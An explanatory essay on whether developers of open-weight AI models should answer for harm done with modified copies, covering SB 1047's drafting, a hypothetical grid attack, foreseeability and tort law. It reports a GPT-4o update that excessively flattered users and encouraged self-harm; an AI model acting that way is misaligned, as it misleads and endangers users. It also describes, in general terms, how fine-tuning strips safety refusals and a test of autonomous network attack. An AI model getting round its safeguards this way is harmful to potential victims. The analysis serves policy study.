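# Should the original developer of an AI model answer for harm done with modified versions of it?

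## How models are modified after release, and what it means to answer for harm

The original developer of an AI model is the person or company that trained it. Other people may later modify the model, and the modified copy, or derivative, can behave in ways the original developer tried to prevent. If someone uses a derivative to do serious damage, the victims can seek compensation from that user or from whoever modified the model, but either may be penniless or impossible to find, while the original developer is usually easy to find and often rich. Legislators and legal scholars disagree about whether the original developer should bear any of the responsibility, and the dispute intensified in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped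 to prepare, lists responsibility for such harm among the open problems for policymakers, stating that it is "unclear who should be held accountable" when people modify openly released models for harmful purposes.

### Weights, release and safeguards

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the network vast amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake to improve the next attempt. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A shorter second stage, post-training, shapes the model for particular uses. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading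 model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

All this produces a computer file. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). The download fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access to the model. Users of this hosted service send requests through an app, or from their own software through a programming interface (an API), and never hold the weights. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight and lets anyone download, run and change it. Between these options, some companies keep the weights but let customers retrain the model through the API, within limits the company sets. Others offer one model both ways. Amazon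 did this in December 2026 with Ergo, which customers can use through Amazon's cloud or download and run on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

People often call open-weight models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term because many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so an outsider could not rebuild the model from scratch. These omissions matter less for liability, because a person can modify a model with only its weights.

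A developer can withdraw a model it hosts but not weights it has published. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete their own copies, which deters casual users but does not remove copies on private disks.

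Safeguards are the training and filters that should stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A filter is separate from the model. It screens what users send in and what the model sends back, and blocks what looks dangerous. Users of a hosted service cannot switch the filter off, but anyone running downloaded weights can leave it out. In safety training, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help acquiring a chemical weapon. This training changes the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps the refusals.

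A model's safeguards can also be trained away by fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data, usually much less than was used in pre-training. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the method is the same whether the data are legal contracts or answers to questions that the model used to refuse. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make the process burdensome. Yet one team cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model, an early open-weight release from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

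### Three things a modifier can do

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else built. It distinguishes removing safeguards from improving capabilities, and its list of techniques also includes writing software around a model. These three acts raise different questions about the original developer.

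Removing a model's safeguards leaves its abilities roughly unchanged. If the model could already write working attack code but refused to, it will now write the code. A modifier can weaken safeguards unintentionally, since fine-tuning on harmless and widely used data sets can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Adding a capability that the original model lacked or had only weakly takes suitable data, some expertise, and usually more money than removing refusals, though still much less than the original training. Williams and colleagues draw on work by Davidson and others, who found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. That study also covered other techniques, and most of the enhancements it examined raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A capability added for a legitimate purpose can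 also be misused. For example, a security firm might train a model to find software flaws so that it can repair them, but criminals could use the same model to find flaws to exploit.

A modifier can also build the model into a larger system without changing its weights. The added software, called scaffolding, gives the model a memory and tools such as a web browser, and lets it work through a long task step by step. ChatGPT is such a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models OpenAI has used in it. With the right scaffolding, a model that could only describe how to probe a computer network can probe one itself. Whether adding scaffolding counts as modifying the model depends on the definition. Williams and colleagues include it, but a statute that covered only changes to the weights would exclude it.

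The great majority of modifications are probably made for ordinary commerce, research or tinkering. Williams and colleagues reported more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. In March 2026 the American company Cursor confirmed that it had built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model came from the base (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). In a message that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called this the kind of open ecosystem it loves to support.

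Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of damage from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggested that this may be partly because injuries are hard to trace to a particular modification. In at least one field, though, the harm is well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The catastrophes that dominate the argument over liability, such as attacks on infrastructure, are forecasts, so anyone assigning responsibility for them has to reason from hypothetical cases.

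### A standing example

Suppose company A spends $150 million training a large model, using 2×10^26 operations (individual arithmetic calculations, the usual measure of how much computing went into a model). Company A adds safeguards and publishes the weights. Three modifiers, B, C and E, then each independently make a derivative of A's model.

| Modifier | What the modifier does | Cost | Share of A's $150 million |
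|---|---|---|---|
| B | Strips the safeguards | $300 | 0.0002% |
| C | Adds a dangerous skill | $2 million | 1.3% |
| E | Retrains the model with 4×10^25 operations | $15 million | 10% |

In each case a criminal, D, gets hold of the derivative and uses it in a cyberattack on a power grid. The attack does $600 million of damage, four times what A spent on training.

The attack is hypothetical, but more plausible than it would have been a few years ago. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, ran Kimi K3 against a simulated corporate network in July 2026. The full simulated attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, once someone had told it to and given it access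 to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, and a grid operator should be a much harder target. But several closed models had already completed the same attack, the best in seven of ten attempts, and developers have since released newer open-weight models.

With B, the ability to attack a grid was in A's model from the start, and a $300 job was enough to release it. The question is whether A could properly rely on a barrier that was so cheap to remove. (This assumes that there was a barrier. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations in the institutes' tests, and a model like that leaves B with little to do.)

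C's case is harder for the victim. As released, A's model could not have carried out the attack, and C supplied the missing skill. But C could hardly have produced a dangerous model for $2 million if A had not already spent $150 million. Does providing the original model make A responsible for the skill C added?

E's case is difficult because it is unclear when a derivative stops being A's model and becomes the modifier's own. E used a fifth as many operations as A did, at a tenth of the price. That is a substantial industrial project, and E might fairly be called a developer in its own right. Yet A performed five-sixths of all the operations behind the finished model. By that measure, E changed its base model far less than Cursor changed Kimi K2.5.

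Building the model into a larger system has no separate letter here, because D may well do it in all three cases by connecting the derivative to software for scanning and breaking into networks.

### Four senses of answering for harm

To say that A should "answer" for D's attack can mean at least four things.

Answering for harm can mean that A had a duty to the public, enforced by a regulator. A legislature might require developers to test how well their safeguards survive fine-tuning and let the regulator fine those that skip the test. The fine goes to the state, and A can owe it even if no attack takes place.

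Answering for harm can mean that A must pay damages for negligence, which is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. To collect damages, the grid operator would have to sue A and show both that A fell short of this standard and that the failure led to the loss. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that this requires no new statute, since American law already places a general duty of reasonable care on everyone. In an illustration close to the standing example, a company releases a powerful system without properly checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to create a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that the company would be liable. However, their criminal gets the system directly from the company, and they leave the role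 tort law might play in governing fine-tuners, and so the position of B, C and E, to later work.

Strict liability is a third possibility. A would be liable for harm it caused even if it had taken all reasonable care, though the operator would still have to connect its loss to A's conduct.

Finally, it can mean that A deserves moral blame. Courts don't decide this, and it doesn't always match legal liability. A firm that took every sensible precaution may owe damages under strict liability without deserving any blame. A reckless firm may escape all legal consequences because the statute has a gap or the victim cannot prove that the firm caused the harm.

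The first three senses affect one another in practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations does not usually protect a company that was careless in some other way. But the three are still separate questions, and people often confuse them in public debate. The objection that A should not have to pay for every crime anyone commits with its model applies to strict liability, but people regularly raise it against proposals that would only require tests, or that would make A pay only where it had been careless.

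The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It does not define "penalize", and readers disagree about which ways of answering for harm the clause would rule out. In ordinary usage the word suggests fines and prosecutions. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, paraphrases the clause more widely, as a rule against holding developers liable. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do*, goes further and treats it as a bar to private lawsuits. Another firm, Alston & Bird, considers its intended reach unclear. The framework would also let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, and ordinary negligence law looks like a law of that kind,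 which gives some support to the narrow reading that the clause covers only fines and prosecutions.

Even if the meaning of "penalize" were settled, the words "for a third party's unlawful conduct" would still need interpreting. Tran asks when a duty to design a product safely turns into liability for what somebody else does with it. Suppose a state fines A for failing to test its safeguards against fine-tuning, and the failure comes to light only because of D's attack. A could object that the state is punishing it for D's crime, and the state could reply that the fine is for A's own omission. The state could say the same of damages for negligence, which also depend on A's own failing. That reply would be much harder to make for strict liability, under which A might pay the whole $600 million having done nothing wrong.

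## What SB 1047 said about modified models, and what its opponents objected to

SB 1047 was an attempt to write A's responsibility for the work of B, C and E into law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and by late August legislators had amended it ten times, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The drafts matter because some of the best-known complaints about the bill quoted wording that an amendment had already removed, and some replies to those complaints were true only of later wording.

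### The text the legislature passed

The final version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate a day later. A new model was a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model. Whoever did either kind of training was a "developer", and nearly all the safety duties fell on developers. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts, but the dollar amounts could only have risen with inflation.

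The bill also defined a "covered model derivative", which was broader than the ordinary sense of "derivative" because it included exact copies. The term also covered copies combined with other software or altered by means other than fine-tuning. Fine-tuned copies counted within certain limits, but the wording of those limits is a problem.

Before training began, a developer had to write a safety protocol and then follow it. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, which covered the risk of catastrophe from derivatives as well as from the original model. The developer also had to explain how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", meaning any change to a model's capabilities. The bill's examples included fine-tuning, access to tools and the removal of safeguards, so A could not have tested its model only with the safeguards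 in place.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to build in safeguards that would stop the model and its derivatives from doing so. Critical harms included weapons attacks with mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. D's $600 million attack on the grid would qualify, subject to some exclusions that depend on causation. The developer could not release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. A would have had to make that judgement before publication, without knowing B, C, D or E.

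Some of the developer's duties applied only to derivatives it controlled. A had to guard those derivatives against theft and tampering, be able to shut them down, and report incidents involving them. None of these three duties covered a copy on B's hard drive. The duty of reasonable care and the ban on release had no such limit, and most of the argument about modified models was about these two provisions.

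The Attorney General would have enforced these rules in civil court. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If all of A's $150 million went on computing, the maximum penalties would be $15 million and $45 million. They applied only if the violation had caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap, and in a $600 million case these would matter far more than the penalty.

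In judging whether A had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of A's protocol, how faithfully A followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously A had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The bill did not displace other law, so the grid operator could still have brought its own negligence suit against A.

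### From expert fine-tuning to a $10 million threshold

The draft of 20 March 2024 instead let a developer avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the official analysis for an April hearing. A developer could make this determination if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a "hazardous capability". A capability counted as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, and the draft stated no limit on how much fine-tuning they might do. Later spring drafts kept this test for what they called a "limited duty exemption".

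Under that test, A would have had to consider both the ability B unlocked and the skill C added. But failing it had milder consequences than many critics suggested. According to the Senate committee, a developer that could not make the determination could still train and release its model if it added reasonable safeguards and placed reasonable requirements on people who built derivatives. It had to hold the model back only if an unreasonable risk remained.

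On 20 May, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he was considering changes to the definitions of a covered model and a derivative. The June amendments added the $100 million condition, removed the limited duty exemption, and introduced a fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations, at first with no dollar figure attached. The original developer stayed responsible for a modified model unless the fine-tuning reached that threshold, in which case the modifier became the developer of a new covered model.

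The Assembly's own analysts doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others had fine-tuned. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the analysis for the hearing of 18 June, concluded that the original developer would be "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of its model against any fine-tuning up to the bill's threshold, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." The analysts compared the size of GPT-4's training data, which leaked specifications put at 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one), with the amount of fine-tuning needed to change a model's behaviour. OpenAI said that its models began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the analysts put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million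 of the original training data, whereas the threshold was almost a third of the 10^26 operations that made a model covered. The committee's remedy was to let a state body adjust the threshold from 2027. It otherwise supported the bill and called the requirements "not onerous".

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the last large changes on 15 August, and they entered the text on 19 August, according to Plural Policy's record of the bill. Calvin summarised them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care" throughout. Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent risk. Nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning could become a developer under the bill.

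Calvin presented the $10 million threshold as a protection for the open-source community, and it did protect modifiers. But A remained responsible for the work of every modifier the threshold excused, because that modifier did not count as a developer. The amendments also counted only the fine-tuning that each modifier did itself. If five firms in turn each spent $9 million retraining the same model, none of them would be a developer, even though they had spent $45 million in total. (Calvin expected the courts to deal with firms that split the work deliberately to evade the rule.) Falling computing prices would also have let modifiers do more retraining without becoming developers. At half the price E paid, $10 million would buy more than 5×10^25 operations, over a quarter of what A used to train the model.

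### Where B, C and E would have stood

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written by the bill's supporters, defines a covered model derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, and states that a person who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning has no obligations. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog likewise understood that below $10 million the original model's developer would be responsible. On this reading, the copies made by B and C are derivatives of A's model, and A's duties extend to them. E, which used 4×10^25 operations and spent $15 million, meets both the compute and cost thresholds and becomes a developer itself.

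The official, enrolled text is worded differently. It made a fine-tuned copy a derivative if the fine-tuning used *no more than* 3×10^25 operations and cost *more than* $10 million. B's $300 job and C's $2 million one both cost too little to meet the second condition, so the clause, read literally, leaves out the cheap modifications that had worried people.

| Modifier | Fine-tuning | As the supporters read the bill | Under the literal wording of the fine-tuning clause |
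|---|---|---|---|
| B | $300 | Derivative of A's model | Not a derivative |
| C | $2 million | Derivative of A's model | Not a derivative |
| E | 4×10^25 operations, $15 million | New covered model, with E as its developer | New covered model, with E as its developer |

This looks like a drafting slip. In July the clause had only the ceiling on operations, as the summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) shows. In August the drafters put the same $10 million phrase into the definitions of a covered model and a derivative. The phrase works for covered models, where a large retraining has to exceed both the operations and cost thresholds, but for derivatives it sets a minimum cost where a maximum was needed. LegiPlex's copy of the 22 August draft already has the error, and nobody corrected it before the final votes. A legal summary on Inside Global Tech contains a different error, describing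 derivatives as copies fine-tuned with *at least* 3×10^25 operations.

Taken literally, the clause would have covered very few fine-tuned models. At the price E paid, $10 million buys about 2.7×10^25 operations, and the ceiling of 3×10^25 costs $11.25 million. Only a modifier who spent between those two sums would have produced a derivative by fine-tuning. If computing became about 11% cheaper, that range would disappear. The bill would also have treated methods of modification differently for no good reason. If B had removed the refusals by editing the weights directly, without training, the result would have counted under the separate category for changes unrelated to fine-tuning, which had no cost condition.

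The slip probably would not have freed A. B's copy is still a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million, so it arguably fits the definition of a covered model even without the derivative clause. When D connects the copy to scanning software, it arguably becomes a copy "combined with other software", a category that also had no cost condition. A would still have had duties concerning its own model. It had to test for post-training modifications, however little they cost, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a catastrophe. The bill also required courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. A court would very likely have adopted the supporters' reading, but the case would have started with a respectable argument from A's lawyers about the bill's wording.

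The bill was also not entirely clear about how far A remained responsible for E's model. The Assembly analysts wrote that responsibility "switches over" to a modifier who crosses the threshold, and the definitions support that reading, since E's model is a covered model of its own. But no provision explicitly released A, and A's safety protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

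### What the opponents objected to

Many opponents argued that a developer cannot vouch for a model that strangers will change. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Stability AI, made this argument in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The statement is undated, but it dates from spring 2024, since it mentions Meta's Llama 3, released that April, and quotes the test of expert fine-tuning that was dropped in June. The Alliance pointed out that fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything to the model", which made the limited duty exemption nearly impossible to obtain. It asked the legislature to confine developers' duties to what they can control. A coalition letter, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, also criticized the exemption and went further, claiming that developers would have to guarantee against misuse.

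The Alliance's point was a good criticism of the spring drafts. The original developer can measure what its model does after a given amount of fine-tuning, but no test can rule out every skill that an expert with enough data might add. The June amendments met part of the objection by dropping the exemption and capping the amount of fine-tuning the original developer would answer for. The Assembly's analysts recognized that the cap was very high.

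The National Venture Capital Association raised the same complaint much later, in a letter of 6 August (NVCA, 2024). It objected that developers would have to certify a model as entirely free of hazards "even if someone removes all the protections". The July draft was then current, and the "hazardous capability" language quoted in the letter had been gone since June. No draft had required a model to be entirely free of hazards either. But the complaint was partly right, because both the July draft and the final text required A to take account of people who would remove its protections.

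The requirement for a shutdown capability, which critics called a "kill switch", caused more confusion. The Senate committee's April analysis described it as the ability to stop a model "including all copies and derivative models, on all computers and storage devices". The AI Alliance objected that a developer cannot control a model that others have downloaded. Wiener replied in his May letter that the requirement ended once a model left the developer's possession. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes a June amendment meant to clarify this for openly licensed models.

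The objection came up again in August. Fei-Fei Li (2024), a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in *Fortune* on 6 August that programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody might delete. A day later Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener that no entrepreneur would build on a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August that a developer had no duty to be able to shut down a model once it had open-sourced it.

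The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most careful version of the complaint. In its letter of 2 August, it pointed out that the words "controlled by a developer" in the July draft qualified only derivatives, so the shutdown duty seemed to apply to every covered model, wherever it was. This was a fair reading of the sentence, but it overlooked the definition of a derivative, which included unmodified copies, so the qualification also applied to downloaded ones. The final text settled the matter by adding the same qualification to covered models. Li's and Lofgren's fears about deletion had little basis in the July draft and none in the final text.

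Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would catch startups, because anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to it. The firm confused the definition of a derivative with that of a developer. A startup that modified A's model would have created a derivative, but it would not have become a developer unless it passed the fine-tuning threshold. Below that threshold, the duties concerning the derivative would have stayed with A. The firm's objection about cost was stronger. The July draft defined the threshold only as a number of operations, so smaller companies would have crossed it as computing became cheaper. The $10 million condition, added 17 days after the letter, removed most of that concern.

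Other opponents thought the bill blamed the wrong party. Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, organised a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter was public by 23 June, when the fine-tuning threshold was new. As quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), it placed responsibility for misuse "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", because developers cannot predict every application of their models. A letter described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* similarly complained that companies would bear some responsibility for whatever others created from a downloaded model, despite having almost no control over it.

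Y Combinator added that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, since early drafts required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. On 1 July, Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this categorically false because perjury requires a deliberate lie, not an honest mistake about what a model might do. He was right about the law, though Andreessen Horowitz could fairly reply that executives would be nervous about swearing to estimates of risk. The August amendments removed the perjury provision.

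The fullest answer to the claim that only abusers should be responsible came from a group of academics who urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues argued against the proposal that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than models. They asked what the "application" is when a criminal with no regard for the law uses a model to do massive damage. They thought the cost of the damage should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent it, and not on the victims if this can be avoided. They did not deny that the criminal is responsible too.

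The academics' argument is strongest in B's case. D may be impossible to find and B spent $300, so a rule that only abusers pay leaves the grid operator with the loss. But the academics' principle also assumes that A could have prevented the loss at a tolerable cost, which these facts don't show. That assumption is even more doubtful for the skill C added. Y Combinator's argument is weakest in B's case, because A can foresee that somebody will strip the safeguards from its model without predicting every application of it.

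The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill created any new liability. Wiener said that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under existing law, and that SB 1047 was much narrower because only the Attorney General could use it. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims over purely financial loss, and that the bill added audits, detailed protocols and large penalties. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. In the standing example, the grid operator has no contract with A, so such contracts would do little to protect A. But Wiener's comparison left out that the bill added a well-funded public plaintiff, who could seek separate penalties, to the private lawsuits already possible.

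### Did the bill make the original developer liable for any misuse?

Li's article contains the best-known statement of the charge. She wrote that if someone misuses a model, SB 1047 "holds liable the party responsible and the original developer of that ...", and added that no developer can predict every possible use. Lofgren also claimed that the bill would hold the original developer liable for downstream misuse, and she expected companies to stop releasing open models as a result.

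In an open letter replying to Li, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the bill did not require developers to predict every use. It dealt with a short list of catastrophes, and even for those it required only reasonable safeguards. Russell and colleagues described the limits more exactly. A developer owed damages only if four conditions all held: the harm was a catastrophe of a listed kind or equally grave, the model exceeded the thresholds for cost and computing, the model made a real difference that a search engine or a weaker model would not have made, and the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

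Most misuse fails the first condition. If D had used B's copy to defraud pensioners of $2 million, that would have been a serious crime but far short of a critical harm. The grid attack does meet the first condition, so the case against A would have depended mainly on the fourth. Suppose A had fine-tuned its own model before release, as an attacker would, and had found on good evidence that the model could not attack a grid even without its safeguards. If B's copy later did so anyway, A would have had a strong defence. If A had instead run no such test, or had seen the model succeed and published the weights regardless, the Attorney General would have had a good case based on A's own conduct before release.

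When Li and Lofgren wrote, the July draft still required "reasonable assurance", which sounds more demanding than the final draft's "reasonable care". Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill defined the phrase only by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. That vagueness was a defect, and the Assembly committee's talk of "guaranteeing" safety would not have reassured critics. But a standard that expressly stops short of certainty does not make developers liable for every misuse, so Li's sentence was wrong about the July draft and more clearly wrong about the final one.

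It was also wrong about "the party responsible". SB 1047 imposed no liability on B, C or D, none of whom was a developer, though they would have been liable under other laws, including criminal law. The critics were right that, of the people involved in B's or C's case, the bill singled out A. Whether A had broken the law might depend on a modification that A had not made, did not know about and could not undo, because the duty of care extended to derivatives that A did not control. In his overview, Calvin asked whether the original developer is responsible if a bad actor makes a safe model highly dangerous. He answered that it would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm. A could therefore be liable in B's case if A had also failed to take reasonable care.

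The bill's defenders also simplified it. In his July letter, Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties *and* a catastrophe had followed. But according to Calvin's overview, an August amendment limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, so the draft Wiener was describing can't have included that limit. Even the enrolled text allowed penalties for an imminent threat without a catastrophe, and for violations that caused harms much smaller than $500 million of damage.

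### The veto

Foley & Lardner note that Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 over concerns about which models it covered. In his veto message, he argued that a test based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

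Newsom did not list the responsibility of original developers for modified copies among his reasons, but his first objection bears on it. If A had trained an equally capable model for $90 million, the bill would have imposed no duties on A, or on B, C or E, however dangerous their copies turned out to be. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to draw up a new framework for regulating the largest models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, Wiener's next bill.

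## Foreseeability: could the developer have expected the modification?

The veto left people in the grid operator's position with existing law, chiefly negligence. If the operator sued A over D's attack, A's lawyers would probably argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The test is whether a reasonable person in A's position would have expected this kind of harm, so it would not help A to show that its own staff never thought about power grids. The test depends on what A could have known when it published the weights, not on what became obvious after the attack.

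Foreseeability matters at several points in such a suit. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that courts typically refuse damages for unforeseeable injuries. Foreseeability also affects how much care was reasonable, since nobody has to guard against a danger that no sensible person would expect. And it helps decide whether a criminal's later act relieves the earlier, careless party of liability.

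### What A has to foresee

Before release, A could have predicted that somebody would modify the model, that a criminal would use a modified copy to break into the networks that run critical infrastructure, or that D would use B's copy against this particular grid, on this date, through this weakness. People who argue about whether developers can "foresee misuse" often switch between these three predictions without noticing.

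Courts mostly ask whether the developer could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Expecting modification is not enough, because most modifications are harmless. A developer could expect law firms to retrain its model on contracts without foreseeing that someone would use a modified version to cause a blackout. But the victim does not have to show that the developer could have predicted the particular attack. If a hotel leaves the locks on its guest rooms broken, a burglary is foreseeable even though nobody could predict who would commit it or when.

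The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) recounts an older case that illustrates this. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, kept his books and helped him turn stolen goods into money. Welch killed a man named Halberstam while burgling his house. Hamilton was not there, but a federal appeals court held her liable for the death because violence was a foreseeable risk of the property crimes she was helping with. Nobody had to prove that she knew about that house or victim. Unlike A, Hamilton knowingly helped a criminal, so the case is comparable only in how specifically the court described the harm.

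Foreseeability often depends on how specifically the harm is described. A could foresee almost any harm described as broadly as "damage done with a computer program", but almost none described as specifically as "a regional blackout caused by a copy that a stranger retrained". "A criminal uses an unguarded copy to attack infrastructure" seems a sensible middle level, but no rule requires a judge to choose it. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", and observe that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

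### When a later crime ends the earlier actor's responsibility

A could also argue that, even if it was careless, D was the one who chose to attack. Lawyers call a later act a superseding cause if the law treats it as ending the earlier actor's responsibility.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American common law that courts often follow, though they don't have to. Its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) starts from a rule that favours A. Someone who carelessly creates an opportunity for crime is not normally liable for the intentional crime that another person then commits, unless they realised, or should have realised, that the opportunity might arise and that somebody might take it. Under a companion rule, the careless person also remains responsible if the likelihood of the crime is one of the hazards that made their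 conduct careless. A hotel with inadequate locks, for example, shares responsibility for a burglary because locks are meant to keep burglars out. Under the simpler test in the later *Restatement (Third)*, liability depends on whether the harm came from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

The answer depends on what A did wrong. Suppose A was careless because it published a model that could attack a power grid and whose safeguards anyone could remove for $300. Then B's removal of the safeguards and D's attack are the risks that made the release careless, so neither is a superseding cause. Suppose instead that A's only fault was leaving private medical records in the training data. That would be careless towards the patients, but an attack on the grid is not one of the risks that made it careless.

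Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly write that, under the modern trend, a defendant is not liable for a third party's misuse if it could not have foreseen that misuse. They add that some courts have shielded gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable or too hard to administer. States have reached different results on guns and could do the same on AI.

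### The Supreme Court on misused products and services

Several recent Supreme Court decisions seem at first to favor A. In *Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that allows suits against anyone who aids and abets such an attack by knowingly giving substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms and did too little to stop it.

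The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in someone else's wrong. Otherwise, it warned, "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods and services". The companies had dealt with ISIS at arm's length, as they did with their billions of other users. A offers the same file to anyone who wants it, so it is at least as distant from D as the companies were from ISIS.

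The opinion left some room for other claims. The Court wrote that the plaintiffs' case might have been stronger if they had identified an independent duty in tort to remove the content. It also suggested that a supplier might aid a foreseeable attack by selling sufficiently "dangerous wares" to a terrorist group. Its example was a mail-order pharmacy that had supplied one small-town doctor with at least 300 times as much morphine as an average physician used. That pharmacy knew its customer, but A usually doesn't know who has downloaded its model. According to the law firm Akerman, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was "narrow in important respects".

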